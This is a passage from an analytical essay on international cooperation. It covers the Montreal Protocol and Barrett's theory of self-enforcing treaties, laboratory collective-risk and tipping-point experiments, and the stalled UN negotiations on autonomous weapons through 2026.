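India and China stayed out at first. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India was planning to expand production and use of CFCs. Both countries had large home markets, so the threat to their trade was weaker. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that members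 agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years.

Panels of experts review the science, the effects of ozone loss and the available technology at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a decision that binds all of them without further ratification, although adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. This was a practical response to the Collingridge dilemma, because governments started with modest limits while the science was uncertain and could strengthen them quickly as they learned more.

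In 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases replaced CFCs in many products and do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

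A treaty with good definitions and generous timetables can still fail if countries do better by staying out. According to FAO, the United Nations food agency, an injured country can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice but cannot force it to appear or accept a punishment. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett examined what countries can achieve without a way to enforce compliance, when each is tempted to free-ride on the others' efforts.

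A small example shows why this limit is so severe. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and phasing out a chemical costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. A country acting alone loses 3, and two acting together lose 1 each. Three acting together gain 6 − 5 = 1 each, so a treaty among three is worthwhile. If one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 1. All three therefore stay. But a fourth country would get 8 − 5 = 3 by joining and already gets 6 by staying out. The treaty stops at three members, who gain 1 each, although universal participation would bring every country 195.

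If each country's phase-out instead brought a benefit of only 0.06 to every country, a treaty would need 84 members before it was worthwhile. Even with all 100 countries taking part, each would gain only 1. Barrett concludes that self-enforcing treaties tend to attract fewer members when there is more to gain from them. The result depends on members having no way to penalise outsiders except by giving up their own efforts.

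Trade restrictions provide another way. Suppose there are 21 countries, and each country that phases out the chemical still bears a cost of 5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Each country also gains 0.5 from trading with each of the others. Without a trade ban, joining leaves a country 4 worse off whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Now suppose members trade only with members, and non-members only with non-members. If *z* other countries have joined, a country that joins gets (*z* + 1) − 5 + 0.5*z*, and one that stays out gets *z* + 0.5(20 − *z*).

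| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 10 | Stay out |
| 5 | 3.5 | 12.5 | Stay out |
| 10 | 11 | 15 | Stay out |
| 14 | 17 | 17 | Either |
| 17 | 21.5 | 18.5 | Join |
| 20 | 26 | 20 | Join |

The difference between the payoffs is *z* − 14, so a country gains by joining once more than 14 others have joined. The trade ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which universal membership and no membership are both stable. If a fund pays 2 of the 5 that the phase-out costs a country, its tipping point falls from 14 to 12. The protocol's minimum number of ratifications also helped, because countries could commit before the tipping point without bearing the costs of a small treaty. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg later tested this kind of tipping point in laboratory games.

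Outsiders must also believe that members will impose the ban, even though members would lose some trade too. The protocol's members had a good reason to impose it. If they had kept buying from outsiders, CFC factories could have moved to countries without limits, which would have undone the members' cuts and hurt their companies.

The real restrictions covered only some goods and were much weaker than the total ban in the example. They still seem to have influenced exporters. South Korea, which sold appliances abroad, joined in 1992, and Taiwan followed the rules although it could not join. Inside Climate News describes a shrinking market for non-members and a tipping point that all but forced them to join. But so many countries joined quickly that the restrictions hardly had to be applied, and the fund and falling costs were also changing governments' incentives, so it is hard to say how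 many countries would have stayed out without the restrictions.

### What the United States expected to gain

The American government had an unusually strong reason to act. In 1988 the EPA estimated the costs and benefits to the United States of making the cuts required by the original protocol, either alone or with the other members. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
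|---|---|---|---|
| The United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All members carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them among people not yet born. The totals therefore depend heavily on the value the agency put on a life and on how much it discounted the future. But acting alone would have brought benefits about 65 times the costs, so even a large error would not have changed the conclusion.

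The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, concludes that the Montreal Protocol did not present a prisoner's dilemma, since the United States and some other key countries would have gained from making the cuts alone. He contrasts it with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which the United States refused to ratify. Prominent analyses suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than it would gain, even if every party complied. Orszag and Dinan (2008), commenting on Sunstein's article, note that Britain did the reverse, resisting limits on ozone-depleting chemicals but supporting limits on greenhouse gases. Sunstein attributes both countries' positions to how each government saw its own costs and benefits.

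Other scholars dispute how much these calculations explain. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann challenges Sunstein's use of the ozone case as a lesson in cost-benefit analysis in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012). Daniel Magraw, replying to a later version of Sunstein's article, doubts that the method is reliable and suggests that other considerations may motivate governments. The estimates also explain why the government was willing to sign better than they explain when it acted. The EPA finished its analysis almost a year after the signing, although officials had seen earlier versions. And if the benefits of acting alone so far exceeded the costs, it is odd that the United States had not already gone beyond its spray-can ban.

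They also cover only one country. A small country that stopped using CFCs would have paid the whole cost of doing so while barely affecting the ozone layer. The United States resembled the member with the most at stake in one of Olson's small groups, but other countries still had an incentive to free-ride.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Members had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. Old refrigerators and foam were still leaking it, but the leaks should have been shrinking. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Old equipment could not plausibly explain such an increase, so somebody was probably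 making CFC-11 again. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese companies that made insulating foam. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

A second group, led by Matthew Rigby, used air measurements to find out how much CFC-11 was coming from China. Stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded pulses of the gas when the wind brought polluted air from the mainland. The group used weather models to trace each pulse backwards, then worked out which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the readings. In 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.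 This was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest, partly because many other possible sources were too far from any station.

China questioned the scale of the problem but inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level, and global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in a year. The other members had imposed no trade sanctions.

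The episode supports Coe and Vaynman's theory about inspections that expose no other secrets. Air samples from a Korean island reveal nothing about Chinese military plans or trade secrets, and China could not have stopped anyone from taking them. But the samples could be used to trace the emissions only to a region, so campaigners and Chinese officials still had to find the factories, and the violation had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. Enforcement also depended on a government willing to act against its own companies. The treaty would have faced a much harder test if the government itself had wanted the CFC-11.

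Monitoring is still patchy. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report, and IISD, a research institute that covers the negotiations, lists such discrepancies among the more contentious issues at the members' 2025 meeting. In November 2026 the members encouraged voluntary sharing of data on HFC-23 but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, many of them in the global South. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

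### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Every country has now ratified the treaty, and the Ozone Secretariat says that members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

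The size of the Antarctic ozone hole varies from year to year with the weather. According to NOAA (2026), this year's hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of winds trapped cold air over the continent. It would have covered about 3.5 million square kilometres more if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at the peak they reached in 2000.

A more lasting problem may be the treaty's exemption for chemicals that manufacturers use as raw materials, or feedstocks. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent of these chemicals would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that industrial emissions are now holding back the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that feedstocks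 and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade. Members could close the loophole through the treaty's regular reviews if they agree to do so.

### Was this an easy case?

Sceptics argue that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because the problem was easy. Companies could replace CFCs at a modest cost, the benefits were enormous and no country expected CFCs to give it power over its rivals. On this view, the treaty's design mattered less than the fact that the most important government already wanted what the treaty required. Sunstein's comparison with Kyoto supports this view, but Kyoto also lacked comparable trade restrictions, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

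Defenders of the treaty reply that it helped make the substitutes available. Chemists knew of promising compounds in the 1970s, but companies had little reason to pay for factories and safety tests while CFCs were cheap and legal. In 1986 DuPont said it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The treaty's timetable created that market, and Inside Climate News credits the timetable with giving companies certainty and encouraging innovation. After 1987, rival producers shared the cost of toxicity tests, and electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. The expert panels reported these advances, which helped governments agree on faster cuts.

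This reply is convincing about costs, though the treaty was only partly responsible, because DuPont had anticipated regulation and resumed its research before the signing. It is less convincing about technologies that confer power. A new coolant keeps food just as cold when everyone has it, but a weapon is valuable largely because rivals lack it. A harmless substitute available to everyone would therefore not give a government the advantage it wanted.

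Trade restrictions would also have to outweigh that advantage. In the example with 21 countries, a country that gives up the technology when all the others have joined gains 11 from trade and its own share of the benefit. If it would lose more than 11 by giving up a military lead as well as a cheap chemical, it will stay out even when it is the only country outside.

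## Laboratory games about avoiding a shared catastrophe

Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol only once, so nobody can test whether it would have worked without a feature such as its trade restrictions. Experimenters can add or remove rules in games that small groups play for money, and compare the results. They designed most of the games below with climate change in mind, but their structure also fits other dangers that a group can avert only by joint sacrifice.

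### Paying to avert a probable loss

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. In their experiment, 180 students played a game in groups of six. Each student started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. Players could see what the others had paid but could not talk. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, a random draw decided whether they all lost that money.

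Ten groups played at each of three probabilities of loss. An equal split of the target costs each player €20.

| Chance of losing all savings if the group falls short | Average savings if everyone pays €20 | Average savings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that failed at 10 percent behaved reasonably, because players who paid nothing could expect to keep more. The failures at 90 percent are more troubling. These students all knew the odds, the target was exact and every payment was visible, so they had common knowledge, a shared measure and verification. They had no way to punish a player who paid too little. Half the groups succeeded anyway, so success did not require enforcement, but the other three conditions were far from enough to guarantee it.

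*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that in this game a player who pays less than another can always expect to finish with more, whether or not the group reaches the target. At a 90 percent risk, a player whose money would save the group does better to pay up to €36 than to pay nothing and let the group fail. But each player would rather someone else paid. Because nobody can pay more than €4 in a round, a group that waits too long cannot catch up.

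Inequality adds a dispute about who should pay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeats the 90 percent version and adds games in which players start with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer players bore a disproportionate share of the effort, whereas Olson had expected the members with most at stake to make up for the others.

Communication helps groups avoid the loss, even when promises aren't binding. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a version of the game in which the computer made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When the players took over, the three who had paid nothing were richer but still paid much less than the others. Groups avoided the loss far more often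 if players could announce how much they intended to pay by the end, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

Huynh and colleagues also had five language models play Milinski's game. Four of them paid roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five paid even when there was no risk and paying could only lose them money. So cooperation among copies of these models is weak evidence that they respond to danger.

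### Why a known threshold changes the game

Milinski's students always knew exactly how much they needed to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when players know this only roughly. They compared five versions of a game, each played by 100 students in groups of ten.

Each player had €11 to spend on up to 20 poker chips for a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip that anyone contributed paid each player €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every player lost €15, which came out of a separate €20 so that nobody ended up in debt. Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding, and then made a single binding decision about how many chips to contribute.

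Without the threshold, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who buys even a cheap chip spends 10 cents and gets back only 5, although the chip is worth 50 cents to the group.

The threshold turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 and the nine other players contribute 15 chips each, or 135 in total. If the tenth player also contributes 15, the group is safe. The player has spent €6, keeps €5 and receives €7.50 from the project, for a total of €12.50. A player who contributes nothing keeps all €11 and receives €6.75 from the others' chips, but loses €15 and ends up with €2.75, so contributing is better. If the others contribute nothing, however, the tenth player cannot reach 150 alone and does best to contribute nothing too.

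If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the group is certain to be safe only if all ten players contribute all 20 of their chips. Each would then finish with €10. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1, gives up 5 cents from the project and raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs 15 cents on average, so the player is 80 cents better off. Withholding all ten expensive chips raises the player's average payoff from €10 to €18. But every player has the same incentive, and if they all do this, the group contributes only 100 chips, catastrophe is certain and each player finishes with nothing.

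When players know the threshold, each player's last chip therefore decides whether everyone loses €15. Uncertainty spreads that loss over many chips, so each seems hardly worth buying. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, withholding one chip costs a player an average of €15/*R* plus 5 cents. That equals or exceeds the €1 saved only if *R* is about 15.8 or less, so Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would collapse for wider ranges.

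| Threshold, in chips | Player's average gain from withholding one €1 chip when the group is just safe | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | −€14.05 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | −€0.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of 30–80% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.20 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
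| 135 to 165 | €0.45 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.80 | 77.2 | None for certain, one with a chance of 7% | 18% |

The results changed abruptly at the dividing line the theory predicted. Beyond it, contributions did not fall to zero, partly because the first ten chips were so cheap, but no group in the 140–160 version reached even 140.

The first and last rows come from an earlier experiment by the same economists, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), which also varied what players knew about the damage. Uncertainty about its size did not undermine cooperation, and the worked example shows why. When the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have contributed 135 chips, a player must contribute the remaining 15 to prevent the catastrophe. Contributing nothing gains the player €5.25 before any loss, so contributing is the better choice whether the catastrophe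 would cost €10 or €20.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, however, a bigger loss allows cooperation to survive more uncertainty about the threshold. When that uncertainty spans a range of 100 chips, raising the loss from €15 to €95 would be enough to make full contribution stable. Someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone might therefore hold back even with little idea of where the danger begins. The 2014 experiment did not test this, because it kept the loss at €15. Cooperation would also require the other players to believe in the larger loss.

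A game with one decision is an unusually harsh test of cooperation, because governments can watch one another and adjust. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six, with two opportunities to announce targets and pledges. When players knew that the threshold was $120, the average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 percent. The chance was 42 percent when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, but cooperation did not collapse as it had in the one-shot game.

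Some groups began with the wide range and received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing the range to $84–$156 did not help. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised contributions. The chance of avoiding catastrophe was then 61 percent, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference from 42 percent was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe. Most aimed for about $120, which left an even chance of disaster, although another $2 from each player would have removed the risk.

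### How large a minority must be

Elites are minorities, and a well-known experiment seems encouraging for them. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if not. Every group soon settled on a single name. The experimenters' confederates then began typing the same alternative name in every round.

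In five groups the confederates made up at most 21 percent of the players, and by the end an average of 6 percent of the others had adopted the new name. In the other five they made up 25 to 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted it. In one comparison, the confederates failed in one group and succeeded in another that had just one more of them.

A committed quarter of the group can be enough to spread a new name because players judge what is normal from a few recent encounters. In Centola and colleagues' model, people use whichever name they have met most often in about their last 12 interactions. If a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, a player has about a 1.4 percent chance of hearing it in most of those interactions. If the committed share is 15 percent, the chance is about 0.07 percent. Each player who switches makes others more likely to hear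 the new name, so a small difference in the initial committed share can decide whether the change spreads.

The critical minority can be larger or smaller than 25 percent. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, it rises to about 40 percent if people remember their last 100 interactions, and falls below 10 percent if they like the new name twice as much as the old one. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports that other studies have put the share anywhere from 3.5 to 40 percent. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) finds that it can be very small in some models and depends in a complicated way on how many people interact at once.

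We can't use any of these percentages to estimate how many scientists or companies it would take to stop a race. Changing a name costs a player a few dimes during the transition and nothing afterwards, because the new name works as well as the old one. Nobody gains by being the last to use the old name. If 60 percent of partners use the new one, a player earns an average of 2 cents a round by using it and loses 2 cents by refusing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the last party still racing may gain the most, so a committed minority that stops reduces the competition without giving anyone else a reason to stop.

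An assurance game is closer to Centola's experiment, but the first to stop may lose a lot. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied change under these conditions with 1,020 students. Pairs of players chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but over time one player after another came to earn more from green. Players whose choices did not match paid a penalty, which was largest for those who chose an unpopular colour.

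None of six groups abandoned blue when 43 percent of a group had to switch before the rest would earn more by following, even though everyone would eventually have been better off with green. When different payoffs lowered this share to 30 or 23 percent, 11 of 12 groups switched. Most of the people who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

Andreoni and colleagues also tried to change expectations without changing the payoffs. When players could state their preferred colour in a poll, five of six groups switched to green, although the required share was still 43 percent. Players already knew roughly how many others should prefer green by then, but the poll gave them a common occasion to act on it, much as the father's announcement did for the muddy children. This is better evidence for public declarations than Centola's experiment, because leaving the old norm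 was costly. But every player ended up preferring green, so the experiment does not show that a declaration can persuade a rival who still wants to win to change course.

### From students to rival states

The players in these games were mostly students, and the most they could lose was a small amount of money. Many had equal resources and all decided for themselves, whereas a negotiator has to satisfy a government and a company head has to satisfy investors. A free rider finished a few euros ahead but could not use the money to dominate the other players, as a state might with a new weapon. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) ran a long-term experiment rather than a single session, and found that collective risk changed social norms and promoted cooperation.

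These differences could push the results in either direction. People might take more care when their lives are at stake, but rivalry would make them less willing to fall behind. We can therefore learn little about governments from the games' success rates. The contrast between a known and an uncertain threshold is more useful, because it follows from the incentives and has appeared in several versions of the game.

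Players also knew that the threshold was real, because the experimenters had set it. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that researchers disagree about whether knowing the odds of different thresholds helps groups more than knowing nothing about them. With a new technology, experts may disagree about whether a threshold exists, and AI companies do not agree on how to measure their progress towards one.

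Negotiators can respond by choosing a limit themselves. Governments did this in 2009 when they adopted 2°C as the limit for dangerous warming, although Hurlstone and colleagues point out that there was no scientific consensus that the danger began there. But Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment shows why an agreed limit may not be enough. In the 140–160 version, 69 percent of players proposed a group total of exactly 160 chips, the lowest total certain to be safe, but their groups contributed an average of 117.

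A treaty limit needs its own penalty if crossing it does not bring immediate disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg give the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as an example. In their game, a fine of just over 20 cents for each expensive chip withheld would have made full contribution worthwhile in the 140–160 version, but the 100–200 version would have needed more than 80 cents. An agreement therefore needs a smaller penalty when the danger is measured more precisely, provided that someone can measure each party's contribution.

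## Autonomous weapons: talks without an agreed definition

In the laboratory games, the experimenters told players exactly what would count as failure. No one does this for governments discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to consider restricting these weapons, and for most of that time they could not agree on which weapons the term covered.

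In July 2015 thousands of AI researchers, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They thought an arms race was almost inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead, because the weapons would be cheap and easy to mass-produce. Their example was a small armed drone that hunts for people who fit a description. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the governments in the talks, asking them to prevent such an arms race. Their letter came out on the day a new expert group had been due to meet for the first time, but the meeting had been cancelled because some governments had not paid their contributions.

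The signatories had less power over the danger than the biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974. They could refuse to work on weapons, but armies could still adapt the cameras, chips and image-recognition software that civilian companies were selling on the open market.

### One drone under five rules

Suppose an army has a small drone that carries explosives. Its operator marks ten square kilometres on a map. The drone searches the area for an hour and attacks anyone its software classifies as an enemy soldier. The operator can call it back by radio but does not see or approve the targets. The software does not change during the flight.

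The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The definition covers naval guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Such guns have existed for decades, so the ICRC does not want to ban every weapon that fits its definition. According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC and the United Nations want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the operator cannot predict.

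The US defence department's 2023 directive uses a similar definition but bans nothing outright. It requires senior officials to review many of these weapons and designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". British military doctrine in 2017 used a much narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that understand the intention behind an order. In 2018 China listed five features of the weapons that concerned it: they are lethal, have no human control at any point in the task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting weapons with these features and allowing others that remain under human control.

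| Rule | Is the drone an autonomous weapon? | May the army use it? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC and UN proposal | Yes | No, because it targets people |
| American directive, 2023 | Yes | Yes, after review and with enough human judgement |
| British doctrine, 2017 | No, it does not understand intentions | Yes, under the ordinary laws of war |
| Chinese proposal, 2022 | Not of the prohibited kind, since the operator can recall it and it does not learn | Yes, if it counts as being under human control |

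Each government's preferred wording would barely restrict it. Hardly any army wants a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills indiscriminately, so China could support a ban on such weapons and keep building drones that fall outside it. Britain could promise never to use autonomous weapons while defining them in a way that covered no existing weapon. The American definition is broad, but the rule attached to it is permissive. Katja Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs argues that great powers resist regulation because they want to keep their freedom of action as they compete over strategic technologies. If she is right, a clearer definition would not end the dispute, because it would also show which governments had to give something up.

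Compliance with even a precise definition would be hard to verify. The same drone would no longer be autonomous under any of these rules if its operator had to approve each attack, but a software update could quickly remove that step. Inspectors would probably need to examine the code, which might also reveal how to jam or deceive the weapon. This is an acute case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. Türkiye told the expert group in September 2026 that the group's report should not oblige anyone to share source code or training data, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

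### Control or judgement

Campaigners began calling for "meaningful human control" in 2013. They generally mean that a person should understand what a weapon will do, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to intervene. American officials have preferred the phrase "human judgement". They argue that someone can operate a weapon by hand and still make a poor decision, while an automated weapon may carry out a commander's intentions more accurately.

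The two phrases require different things of the army in the example. A commander who launches the drone on good evidence that only enemy soldiers are in the area has arguably exercised judgement. It is much more doubtful that anyone has meaningful control over the drone an hour later, when a family may have walked into the area. The American view is stronger for missile defence, where waiting for a person to approve each shot could mean losing a ship.

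The text the expert group adopted in September 2026 refers to "control and human judgment". Türkiye immediately said that these words created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia also accepts human control, but told a preparatory meeting that month that states should choose the form of control themselves, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A promise of human control is therefore little guide to what a government will do until the government specifies who decides what and when. This also applies to the statements American and Chinese officials made in November 2026.

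### The definition of September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In 2023 its members instructed the expert group to draft elements of an "instrument" but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years, working from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

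Delegates spent much of that time on single words. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute in 2025 over the word "lethal". Opponents said that lethality was an effect of using a weapon and that autonomous weapons could also injure people or destroy objects. The chair kept "lethal" but added that a non-lethal use would not exempt a weapon. By December 2025 the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) covered weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The extra verb, "identify", might matter a great deal, because a weapon that chooses among targets a person has already identified fits the ICRC's definition but arguably not this one.

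On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus, including what the chair called a working characterisation of these weapons. The chair explained that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected versions based on a system's purpose or primary function. A drone that a pilot normally controls would therefore count if it could also attack by itself. This avoids a weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have to judge one another's intentions.

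The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group of targets. The text covers a weapon that a soldier tells to attack tanks and that selects which ones, but apparently not a weapon sent against a particular formation of tanks that the soldier has picked out. The drone in the example is covered because its operator specifies only a type of person. But the text is not a treaty and does not forbid anyone to use the drone. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

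Reaching consensus also meant weakening the document. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The two countries each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. Austria complained of fundamental last-minute changes but still called the result a solid basis for a treaty.

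The 2023 American directive contains provisions similar to some that American diplomats helped to delete. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that President Donald Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026 and that the government had not published the new version by late September. The United States may have been making room for looser rules at home, or it may have been willing to follow a rule it could change later but not one that others could hold it to.

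### How one state can block a result

The convention's members decide by consensus. According to a United Nations document from the preparations for their second review conference, they had until then never decided anything by vote. Any one of the 128 parties can therefore block an agreement, as in the working group on biological weapons. States that want a treaty have to keep making concessions to get any result, because those satisfied with existing law can wait.

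Few states vote against resolutions on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where every member has a vote and none has a veto. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states voted for a resolution in 2023, with 5 against and 8 abstaining. The full Assembly adopted it that December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The committee's votes were 161 to 3 in 2024, with 13 abstentions, and 156 to 5 in 2025, with 8 abstentions. Russia voted against all three resolutions, and the United States joined it in 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states supported the latest resolution, in 2026. The resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for more discussion without wanting a ban.

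The number of governments willing to negotiate is a better test of support. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, including 66 parties to the convention, just over half of its total. Before the review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding protocol. By the middle of the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

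Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) traces what happened to the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts clearly shows the effect of the consensus rule.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
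| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer,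 said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The case therefore only partly supports the idea that the lack of a common language prevents restraint. Vague terms helped governments avoid commitments for years, and nobody could have drafted a ban without a definition. But two months after governments agreed on a definition, the talks stalled over whether to negotiate at all. Russia and the United States argue that the existing laws of war are sufficient, and Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians. More exact language would help test that argument, but it would not give either government a reason to accept limits on weapons it wants.

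### Leaving the consensus forum

Supporters of a ban can negotiate outside the convention, as they did for landmines. In 1996 the convention's members agreed only on modest limits, so Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines to draft their own treaty, and 122 signed it in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

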